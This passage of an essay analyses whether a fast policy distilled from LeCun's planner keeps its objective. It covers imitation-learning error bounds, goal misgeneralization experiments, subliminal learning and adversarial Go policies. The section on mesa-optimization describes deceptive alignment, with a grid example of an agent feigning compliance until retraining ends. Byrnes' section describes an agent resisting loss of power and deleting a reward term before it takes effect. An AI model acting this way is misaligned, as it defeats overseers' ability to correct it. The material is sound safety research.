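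The policy has a better teacher than a language model does. Human experts are expensive, and LeCun told Manyika that the cost of their answers becomes absurd as the range of questions grows. A planner needs only computing time to produce answers. With enough of them, the premise might become true, at least in the training environment. The number needed depends on how mistakes accumulate.

### How small errors add up

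Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). A task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner copies an expert, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

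The square comes from what can happen after a first mistake. Suppose the kitchen robot drifts toward the counter. The planner never drifted there, so the training data contain no example of how to get back, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs up to $T$, a mistake at the second up to $T-1$, and so on. Each first mistake has a probability of at most about $\varepsilon$, so the expected extra cost is at most

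$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this sum is about 5, and the simpler bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10. The largest possible cost of a run is 100, so under the simpler bound an error rate of one in a thousand could add as much as a tenth of that.

If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through all 100 steps without one is $0.999^{100}$, or 90.5%. LeCun uses the same formula in his case against language models. It also underlies the classic worry about behavior cloning, and it applies equally to a policy cloned from a planner. In the form of distillation LeCun proposes, the training states lie on the planner's path, so the quadratic bound is the relevant one.

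### Asking the planner again

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's runs and then acts for itself. For each state the learner reached, the expert supplies the action it would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. If the robot drifts toward the counter in one round, the next round's training data includes the expert's actions for getting back.

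With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to the order of

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on states that the learner itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the result is $0.1u$, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If the planner can always recover from a single mistake at a cost of 3, the bound is 0.3.

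Some mistakes can't be undone. A robot that falls down the stairs at the first step may lose the whole run, in which case $u$ is 100 and the bound is back at 10. DAgger helps most where errors are easy to undo, but guardrails often exist for errors that are hard to undo. The two values of $\varepsilon$ can also differ, because a policy may match the planner less closely in the unusual states it reaches by mistake.

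A planner suits this method much better than a human expert. A person must label thousands of frames from someone else's drive with the right steering angle, without feeling how the car responds, and will get tired. A planner can start from any state that the perception module can represent, including dangerous ones that engineers would rather simulate than reach in a real car. It also applies the same objective every time.

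Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used a planner as the expert in one of their experiments, on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The planner had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the image. A learner trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and its runs contained no examples of standing right next to one. With DAgger, the learner got stuck there during training, was trained on the actions the planner would take from those positions, and learned to get free.

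Expert iteration, the method described earlier for the game of Hex, has the same advantage because its positions come from the apprentice's own play. The remaining drawback is computing time. At the 16 seconds per action given earlier for Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, 10,000 answers would take about 44 hours on one machine. Engineers can divide this work among many machines and do it before the robot has to act.

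### Corrections to the classic bound

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra revised part of this picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ treats the error rate as given, but longer recordings also contain more examples from which to learn. Suppose that one network chooses the actions at every step, that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Then the extra cost is at most of the order of

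$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total cost of a run. The fraction limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and the fraction doesn't grow with the run's length.

Suppose the chance of a departure is 0.1, as in the example when $T\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the runs double in length while their number stays the same. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.001, the classic bound would rise from 10 to 40. Under the newer analysis, the chance of a departure stays at 0.1, so with costs of up to 1 per step the bound rises only from 10 to 20. If a run can cost at most 1 in total, for instance if the only penalty is for failing to deliver the plate, the bound stays at 0.1. Foster and his co-authors showed that, without further assumptions, asking the expert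 for more answers during training cannot improve on this in general.

This supports the claim that the policy's errors shrink with data, but the result assumes that some policy in the set matches the expert exactly. The planner compares many action sequences before choosing one, and a single pass through a small, fast network may not reproduce that choice in every state. In that case, more data reduces the error but cannot eliminate it.

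Continuous actions cause a different problem, because a policy that outputs motor commands will nearly always be slightly off, whereas a chess policy can choose exactly the planner's move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in some tasks where small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state.

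A simplified example illustrates how this can happen. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from its intended path, let $a$ be its steering correction, and let

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + a_t.$$

Without steering, the robot's distance $x$ from the path shrinks by 10% per step. The planner stays exactly on the path, so every recording has $x = 0$ and $a = 0$. A policy that steers by $a = 0.2x$ matches all of these recordings. But if something nudges the robot off the path, this policy makes the distance grow by 10% per step, and a nudge of 0.001 centimeters becomes about 14 centimeters after 100 steps.

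The theorem covers methods that learn only from the expert's own runs and produce a smooth policy whose action depends on the current state alone, without significant randomness. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid the problem, and so can training on recordings with enough variety around the expert's path. A planner can provide this variety. In the example, the planner's answer for a single state with $x = 1$ would show that steering by 0.2 is wrong. So for robots, it matters a great deal whether engineers only record the planner or also keep asking it about states off its path.

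### When the environment changes

All of these bounds concern the training environment, and the error rate $\varepsilon$ is an average over the states that the expert or the policy reaches there. The tile-avoiding policy made no errors in its training rooms, so both the classic bound and the DAgger bound give an extra cost of zero. It still broke vases once some of them stood on light tiles. More rounds of DAgger in the old rooms would not have helped, because those rooms had no vases on light tiles to ask the expert about.

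An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 could mean that the policy errs at random, or that it always fails in one situation that comes up once in a thousand steps. Both policies have the same bound in the training environment. But in a house where that situation comes up every tenth step, the second policy has an error rate of 0.1. The classic bound is then $100^2 \times 0.1 = 1000$, ten times the largest possible cost of a run, so it offers no assurance. "Approximation error" fairly describes both policies' errors, but only the first policy's are likely to stay small in a new environment.

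A defender of the view can reply that the planner should take over in the new house. Its choices there would provide the missing examples, and after enough rounds of retraining the bounds would apply to the new house as well. This is an advantage over a system whose teacher is no longer available. But the agent must recognize that the house is new before the policy makes a serious mistake, and its world model must still predict well there. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, which would at least warn the agent about a poor model. Without such a warning, the planner could choose bad actions, and the policy would learn to repeat them.

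## The view that the policy can learn a goal of its own

A policy's mistakes in an unfamiliar house might all serve a single outcome, rather than being isolated like misprints in a table of logarithms. The robot might bring about that outcome as skillfully as it did everything else in training, although the fixed objective gives no credit for it. It would then be more accurate to say that the robot has a goal than that its policy contains some unrelated errors. More examples from the familiar houses would only make it better at pursuing that goal.

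### Why training leaves the goal open

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave this worry its standard form. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. When training produces a network that does this, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the function that training itself maximizes. If the network always finds the best behavior for its own objective, training amounts to

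$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the resulting behavior. The mesa-objective influences training only through the behavior it produces. Any two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior on the training data therefore get the same score.

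In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Engineers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the blue doors, or it may reliably go to the red objects. It can also fail altogether, but the change of color shouldn't damage its ability to navigate. That ability serves either goal, so the agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong one.

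The vase example had the same ambiguity, and the starting weights determined how training resolved it. Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to expect that training will often resolve such ambiguity in favor of a proxy, a goal that was only correlated with the intended one.

One reason is that networks tend to fit simple functions. Many goals fit the training data, and usually some are easier to represent than the intended one, so these simpler proxies have an advantage.

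A proxy can also save computation. People care directly about food and pain, although natural selection favored their ancestors for reproducing. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. In the same way, a robot that avoids dark tiles doesn't have to recognize vases or predict that they will break.

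The last reason is the order in which networks learn. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps to acquire the base objective later, because gradient descent improves each part of a network given the current state of the other parts. To pursue a proxy, the network needs to represent how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective by way of the proxy, it also needs to represent how the proxy affects the base objective, which is useful only once the first representation is in place.

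In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is to press buttons behaves identically to one whose goal is light. The reward arrives with the light rather than the button press, so the environment contains the information needed to tell the goals apart, but training that selects by behavior can't use it. Distillation makes this worse, because a policy that learns by copying a planner's actions is trained on a record of the state and the button press that leaves out the reward.

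Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative. They ran no experiments and believed the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### What a built-in planner changes

LeCun's design already contains a search procedure written by engineers. Hubinger and colleagues think that hard-coded search, such as the Monte Carlo tree search in game-playing programs, could reduce the benefit of learning a second search procedure.

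Their toy model explains when learned search pays off. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own behavior. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself. Training divides the remaining bits among the situations, but the network can apply all of its own search to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

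$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 10 bits of training, so that $f(x) = 10x$. With 5 situations, the total per situation is $200 - x$, and the best network does no searching. With 100 situations, the total is $10 + 0.9x$, so the greater diversity favors learned search. A network with no search gets 10 bits per situation, and a network with the most search that $P$ allows, $x = 100$, gets 100.

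By Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, a Mode-1 policy would more likely be a collection of rules of thumb than a mesa-optimizer. LeCun wants several policies, each specialized for some set of tasks, which keeps $N$ small. Each policy also has to answer in a single pass, which limits $x$, and the built-in planner can handle the situations that need real search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that pressure for speed makes a learned optimizer less likely, but also makes any optimizer that does arise more likely to pursue a proxy for the intended goal, because a proxy takes less time to pursue. A policy may not need explicit search to have a learned value. A network might reliably steer toward or away from an outcome, by a limited range of means, without comparing plans internally.

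Hard-coding the search also doesn't determine the goal if part of the goal is learned. Hubinger and colleagues consider a system that trains a model to predict the base objective and plans against that model. They conclude that the model will "still be underdetermined off-distribution". LeCun's learned critic has this problem. His intrinsic cost avoids the problem because engineers write it by hand, but it isn't used to choose Mode-1 actions.

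The most alarming case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training in order to keep a different goal. For example, an agent might want to reach corner B of a small grid while training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will act five times, and engineers can retrain it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B immediately, they retrain it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. This strategy requires a goal that lasts beyond the next training update, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of retraining will end. There is little reason for a network that turns a view of a kitchen into motor commands to learn any of these. If a policy did learn them, asking the planner for more answers wouldn't help much, because the policy would agree with the planner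 whenever the answers were being used to correct it.

### Christiano's question about distillation

Before Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper, Paul Christiano had asked whether a fast copy keeps the good qualities of a slow original. In his scheme, those qualities come from a person rather than from a robot or a hand-written cost function. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, describes the scheme, which is known as iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to copies of an AI assistant. Together, the person and the copies are slower but more capable than one assistant. Engineers then train a new assistant to give the combined answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the new assistant.

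In a 2017 essay, Christiano compared this to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program that learns from its own tree search in the same kind of loop as AlphaZero.

The scheme works only if both steps preserve alignment. Even if the person and the copies always give honest, helpful answers, the new assistant could match them on the training questions and behave differently on others. In *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018), Christiano argued that good average performance in training is not enough when a single failure could do irreversible damage. He saw three possible remedies, all unproven at the scale he had in mind: searching for inputs on which the system fails and training on them, examining how it works internally, and formally verifying its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that people couldn't properly assess his scheme, among other proposals, without knowing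 how likely training is to produce learned optimizers.

The first remedy is easier to apply to LeCun's design than to Christiano's scheme, in which someone must judge whether a strange answer is bad. LeCun's objective is fixed, so a computer can generate unusual states, run the planner and the policy on each, and compare the resulting costs. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the task could still become very large. If the length of a goal's description measures how hard it is to learn, a goal that takes 30 bits has about a billion shorter rivals, and training must include a situation that counts against each of them. The number of situations needed may be much smaller, since one situation can count against many rivals at once. If each ruled out half of the remaining rivals, 30 situations would be enough. The engineers would still have to produce the right situations, and a simulator that puts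 every vase on a dark tile will never generate them.

### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey and colleagues showed the effect in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent jumps over gaps and enemies and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, often ignoring the coin.

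Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind described more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022). These cases matter for LeCun's guardrails because the designers had specified the reward correctly, and some agents still pursued something else.

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco) | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Agent runs to the end |
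| Maze (Langosco) | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent goes to the corner |
| Keys and chests (Langosco) | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collects more keys than it can use |
| Apples and shields (Shah) | Short episodes of 25 steps, with monsters about | 200 steps, with the monsters eventually gone | Agent still collects shields in preference to apples |
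| Colored spheres (Shah) | A partner visits the spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in the wrong order | Agent follows the partner and loses points |
| Arithmetic (Shah) | Examples with two unknown quantities each | No unknown quantities | Language model asks a needless question before answering |

Some of these results support a learned goal better than others. The CoinRun agent may want to reach the end of the level, but a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would look much the same. The key-collecting agent's behavior is harder to explain as a habit, because the keys are in different places in every level and it has to find a new route to each one. In training, there were more chests than keys, so a key was always worth having. The agent seems to have learned to treat keys as worth collecting for their own sake, much as the kitchen robot described earlier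 might have learned to avoid windows.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent ran past the coin much less often when they placed it at random in only a few percent of the training levels. This is encouraging for LeCun's design, since a planner could label a few percent of unusual rooms with little extra computation. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position.

When several goals fit the training equally well, a trivial detail can decide which one an agent learns. In another of Langosco's mazes, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They tended to go for the gem, which suggested a preference for color over shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the task and ran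 them for over 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one color channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance events, could change an agent's preference. So even for one architecture and one set of data, there may be no one goal that is consistently easiest to learn.

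In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied the problem mathematically and in small grid worlds. Standard training maximizes the average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000 and missing it loses 10 points, an agent that always misses it loses only 0.001 points on average, so training may never correct it. The alternative is to minimize the largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. The rare level then counts for its full 10 points. They proved that misgeneralization, as they define it, can persist when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. Practical methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust than random sampling, although they didn't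 always find the ideal policy.

Regret is normally hard to calculate because nobody knows the best possible score. A planner with a good world model can estimate that score. LeCun's design can therefore find the rooms where its policy does badly on the fixed objective, provided the range of possible rooms includes them.

Tu Trinh, Mohamad Danesh and colleagues tested a different remedy in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They let CoinRun agents get help from a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, much as a policy might hand control to the planner. Help improved the scores, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered it only after the agent had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all. The agent could succeed in training without detecting the coin, so moving the coin didn't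 make the situation register as unfamiliar. If the planner is to take over in a new house, as the defender proposes, the switch therefore needs a trigger other than the policy's own measure of familiarity.

### How far the experiments bear on a copied planner

Nearly all of these agents learned by reinforcement, in which training strengthens whichever of the agent's actions led to reward. The arithmetic case is an exception, because its language model, DeepMind's Gopher, had learned to predict text and picked up the pattern of asking questions from examples in its prompt. Neither procedure is the same as copying a planner that works from a fixed objective.

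A direct test would be easy to set up in CoinRun. Engineers would give a planner the game's rules and a penalty for not having the coin, record its play in levels where the coin is at the end, train a policy on the recorded actions, and then move the coin. The planner would turn back for the coin. Nothing in the policy's training data would favor turning back, because every recorded action fits "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well. The argument from underdetermined goals therefore also applies to distillation. The experiments don't show how often a copied policy would make the wrong choice, or whether it would pursue the end of the level as a goal.

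Go programs of the AlphaZero type contain policies distilled from a planner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit one of them, the leading open-source program KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can easily beat the opponent. It lures KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture, apparently because KataGo misjudges the ring as safe. KataGo failed in these unfamiliar positions even with search switched on. It was still playing to win by the same rules, so the case supports a loss of competence under distribution shift more than a change of goal, in which KataGo would have competently pursued some other result.

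### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud, Minh Le, James Chua and colleagues found another way that copying can transfer a disposition. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed every output in the wrong format and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student had seen no mention of owls, but when asked for its favorite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

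Harmful traits transferred too. One teacher had learned to write insecure code, which had also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while control models did so less than 1% of the time.

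The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Let both networks start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training shift its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

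$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input, and usually moves closer to it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and also show the effect in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy from training on noise images and on outputs unrelated to digits.

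In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi, Elias Kempf and colleagues found that the transfer in language models depends mostly on the rare places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, most of the effect vanished. Even rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

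A planner is a search procedure that uses a world model and a cost function, not a copy of the policy's starting network with its weights changed by some $\Delta$. The proof therefore doesn't apply to plain distillation from a planner, and the failure of transfer between unrelated models suggests that the effect would be weak or absent there. The planner's preferences still affect the policy through the actions the planner chooses.

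In a loop like AlphaZero's, the policy and the planner are less separate. An earlier version of the network guides the search, so its quirks affect the targets for the next version, which starts from nearly the same weights. Cloud and colleagues didn't test whether a trait can pass through the search to the next version. Their result applies more directly if engineers use one policy to train another from the same starting weights, for example to merge several specialists. In that case, checking the first policy's recorded actions for bad behavior might not be enough to keep its faults out of the second.

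### Byrnes and the actor's own values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on agents with brain-like designs, criticized LeCun's proposal in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He objected mainly to the intrinsic cost. An agent that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to stop people from withholding power, and he argued that nobody knows what code would make it care about people. He also pointed to the critic, which must estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Since the planner looks for plans with a low estimated cost, it will tend to find those the critic wrongly rates as excellent.

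In the comments, a reader objected that the labels on LeCun's modules could mislead. The reader said that the actor's values might differ from the critic's output, and that some planning or evaluation could end up in modules that weren't meant for it. Byrnes answered that his post was about the planner, critic and world model doing their normal jobs and together producing a plan to kill people, which he called "the obvious, central type of alignment failure". He gave a world model that secretly contains a complete planning agent as an example of a more exotic failure, and thought such failures were quite unlikely in this kind of system and could be effectively mitigated.

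The reader partly agreed but still argued that training, which is supposed to make the actor maximize the critic's output, may instead converge on an actor that maximizes something else. The reader considered this an ordinary failure, and the exchange ended there.

The reader has the stronger argument on this point. A hidden planning agent inside a world model would be a surprising structure, so it is reasonable to think it unlikely. But imperfect training data is enough to give an actor a proxy goal, and ordinary training produced something close to this in the key-collecting agent. Byrnes may still be right about priorities, because a planner that searches freely for ways to minimize a badly written cost function could do more damage than a fast policy with a slightly wrong goal, and fixing the policy would not fix the cost function.

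His recent writing keeps the same emphasis. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), from 2026, the danger he describes is an agent that learns by reinforcement and plans with a world model and a critic. His July 2026 Q&A, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, treats goal misgeneralization as a second problem, alongside badly written objectives. He locates it in the part that judges whether a new outcome is good or bad, such as a critic or a learned reward model. For instance, if one term of the reward function has never come into play, the agent has learned no concern for it, and a sufficiently capable agent might delete the term before it takes effect.

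Byrnes also accepts that such agents may come to want something other than their reward function. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent with muddled or unintended goals can still be indifferent to whether people live. This is close to the commenter's point, although Byrnes doesn't apply it to a policy that has learned from a planner.

Byrnes exempts today's language models from the argument because, he says, they choose their actions mostly by imitating data that people created. A distilled policy imitates the output of search instead, so if he is right about what search produces, the exemption does not apply to it.

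### Teaching the actor good values on purpose

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is LeCun's term for the hierarchical world model at the center of his design. Leventov proposed adding a module, the "Altruism Controller", to track how much the agent's plans are driven by concern for people and how much by things like power and resources. Selfish motives are harmless in some contexts, such as when a robot plans its arm movements to save energy. But if they dominated a plan for the whole day, where they normally don't, the module could prompt the configurator to adjust the actor to produce more considerate plans. Leventov conceded that the module could fail and that the robot could tamper with it.

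Leventov also wanted the critic to have components that assess whether a plan shows a sound grasp of ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes objected that he had no idea what code this would require, and Leventov answered with a second post proposing an "exemplary actor", a system built on a language model. The agent would learn from this system's outputs as examples of good conduct.

This proposal would deliberately use the process that worries Hubinger and Christiano. It assumes that a network can learn good judgment from a teacher's examples and apply it in situations the examples don't cover. If it can, a flawed teacher, or examples that also fit another goal, could give the actor a lasting disposition that doesn't match the fixed objective. But the actor might learn only which plans the exemplary system made in which situations. It would then behave considerately in familiar situations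 without having acquired any concern for people that could guide it in new ones.

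## The view that the policy learns habits, not values

An actor that has learned only which plan goes with which situation has acquired habits. The same could be true of any policy trained from a planner. In an unfamiliar house, the robot would repeat what it had done in similar-looking situations, and its mistakes would have no common purpose. More training from the planner would replace old habits with better ones, but the policy would still not care how its actions turn out.

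### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, drew a distinction that helps to make this view precise. He wrote the post for Conjecture, an AI safety company. A direct optimizer deals with each new situation by searching for an action that scores well. His examples are Monte Carlo tree search and AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. An amortized optimizer learns a map from situations to solutions, using examples that someone or something has already solved, and then applies the map to new situations. In notation adapted from a reader's reply, with $x$ for the situation and $y$ for a possible action, the direct optimizer computes

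$$g(x) = \arg\min_y L(x,y),$$

and the amortized optimizer computes

$$g(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(y, f_\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the objective, $D$ is the set of solved examples, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded one. The direct optimizer uses $L$ in every decision, but the amortized optimizer never uses it, even if whoever solved the examples did. LeCun's planner is a direct optimizer, and a policy that copies it is an amortized one.

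Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers generalize differently. A direct optimizer can suddenly do something unlike anything it has done before, because a longer search may find a plan with a better score. With unlimited computing power, it would find the best action. A direct chess program needs only the rules and enough time, whereas an amortized one must be trained on millions of games. The danger with a direct optimizer lies mostly in its objective, since a powerful search will find whatever the objective wrongly rewards.

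With unlimited computing power, an amortized optimizer would make the best possible estimate of what solutions look like from its examples. If the examples contain nothing like the solution to a problem, even that estimate won't supply one. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment, the model predicts text like what it has seen, so its best prediction is what people today would write if they speculated about such a book. Millidge therefore expects an amortized agent to stay close to its earlier behavior in new situations. It can still misgeneralize, which for him means giving a dangerous action a higher probability than the examples justify. Its designers have to get the dataset right as well as the objective.

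Readers raised two doubts that matter for a policy trained from a planner. The first was why developers would use extra computing power to fit a fixed dataset when they could use it to produce a larger one. If a planner generates the examples, they will include any undesirable plans the planner finds. In a loop like AlphaZero's, the planner also keeps improving on the latest policy, so after many rounds the policy can be far from where it started. The second doubt was about scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls as its size and data grow. Millidge thinks developers could use these laws to predict how amortized agents will behave outside their training conditions. A reader pointed out that the laws concern data like the training data, and that nobody can list all the ways new data might differ.

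Millidge thinks it may be possible to give amortized agents "a general fuzzy notion of 'human values'", which he considers impossible with a direct optimizer. He doesn't claim that amortized agents lack values. To conclude that a policy learns only habits, one must also assume that its mapping from states to actions contains no preference for particular outcomes.

The most serious objection in the replies is that a learned map may itself contain a direct optimizer. Sometimes the best way to predict a solver's answer is to solve the problem, and training might produce a network that does this. Millidge raised the possibility himself in a postscript and connected it with mesa-optimizers. He thought current networks leave little room for powerful search, because search has to repeat and branch, while a network has a fixed number of layers. One reader replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer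 requires, and that language models imitate goal-directed people too well to be doing nothing like search. Another answered that a large stock of rules of thumb could produce the same behavior.

Millidge also considered search spread over several passes, in which a network reads its own earlier output. A language model can do this when it writes out its reasoning. A Mode-1 policy has less opportunity to do this, although it can look things up in the short-term memory.

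### Outcome devaluation

The two formulas suggest a test, in which engineers change $L$ without giving the agent any new examples. A direct optimizer would change its behavior at the next decision, while an amortized one would behave as before. Psychologists use the same test, which they call outcome devaluation, to separate habits from goal-directed actions in animals. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2018) gives the everyday example of someone who has promised to buy toilet paper on the way home, but whose habitual route, though quick and automatic, doesn't go past the shop.

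Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the test on rats.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food without having to press for it.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters made one of the foods repellent by following it with an injection that caused illness. Some rats came to dislike the food from the lever, and others the free food.
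3. The experimenters gave the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

The test has to take place without food. If pressing still delivered the spoiled food, a rat could learn during the test to stop, and the experimenters would not know what it had learned beforehand.

The rats that disliked the lever's food pressed the lever less than the others. They had never received the food from the lever after coming to dislike it, so they must have combined the knowledge that pressing brings this food with the knowledge that the food is now bad. A planner combines the same two kinds of knowledge when it predicts a result with the world model and scores it with the objective.

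Habits appeared after longer training. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group but had no clear effect in the second. The heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they had learned to refuse. Their refusal shows that they had registered the food's new value, but that value no longer controlled their pressing.

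A failed devaluation test doesn't always indicate a habit. An animal that is confused, or has forgotten which food the lever produces, would also keep pressing.

### Stored values or repeated actions

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential explanation of such habits in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (2005). They described a planning system and a habit system, with a rule for deciding which of them controls an action. Their habit system learns by model-free reinforcement learning, which means that it uses past rewards without predicting what an action will lead to. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. In the simplest case, where the reward $r$ follows immediately, the update is

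$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the food loses its appeal while the lever is away, the stored number for pressing stays high, because the rat hasn't pressed since.

The number is a value only in the reinforcement-learning sense. It is attached to an action in a situation, so unlike a learned value, it gives the rat no reason to look for another way to get the food.

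Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, took reward out of the habit system entirely. In their model, an action becomes a habit because the animal takes it often, whatever the result. The habit strength $H$ follows the rule

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}(a) - H(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a)$ is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for all others. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a rat presses the lever every time, the strength of pressing rises from 0 to $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88, after 20 presses.

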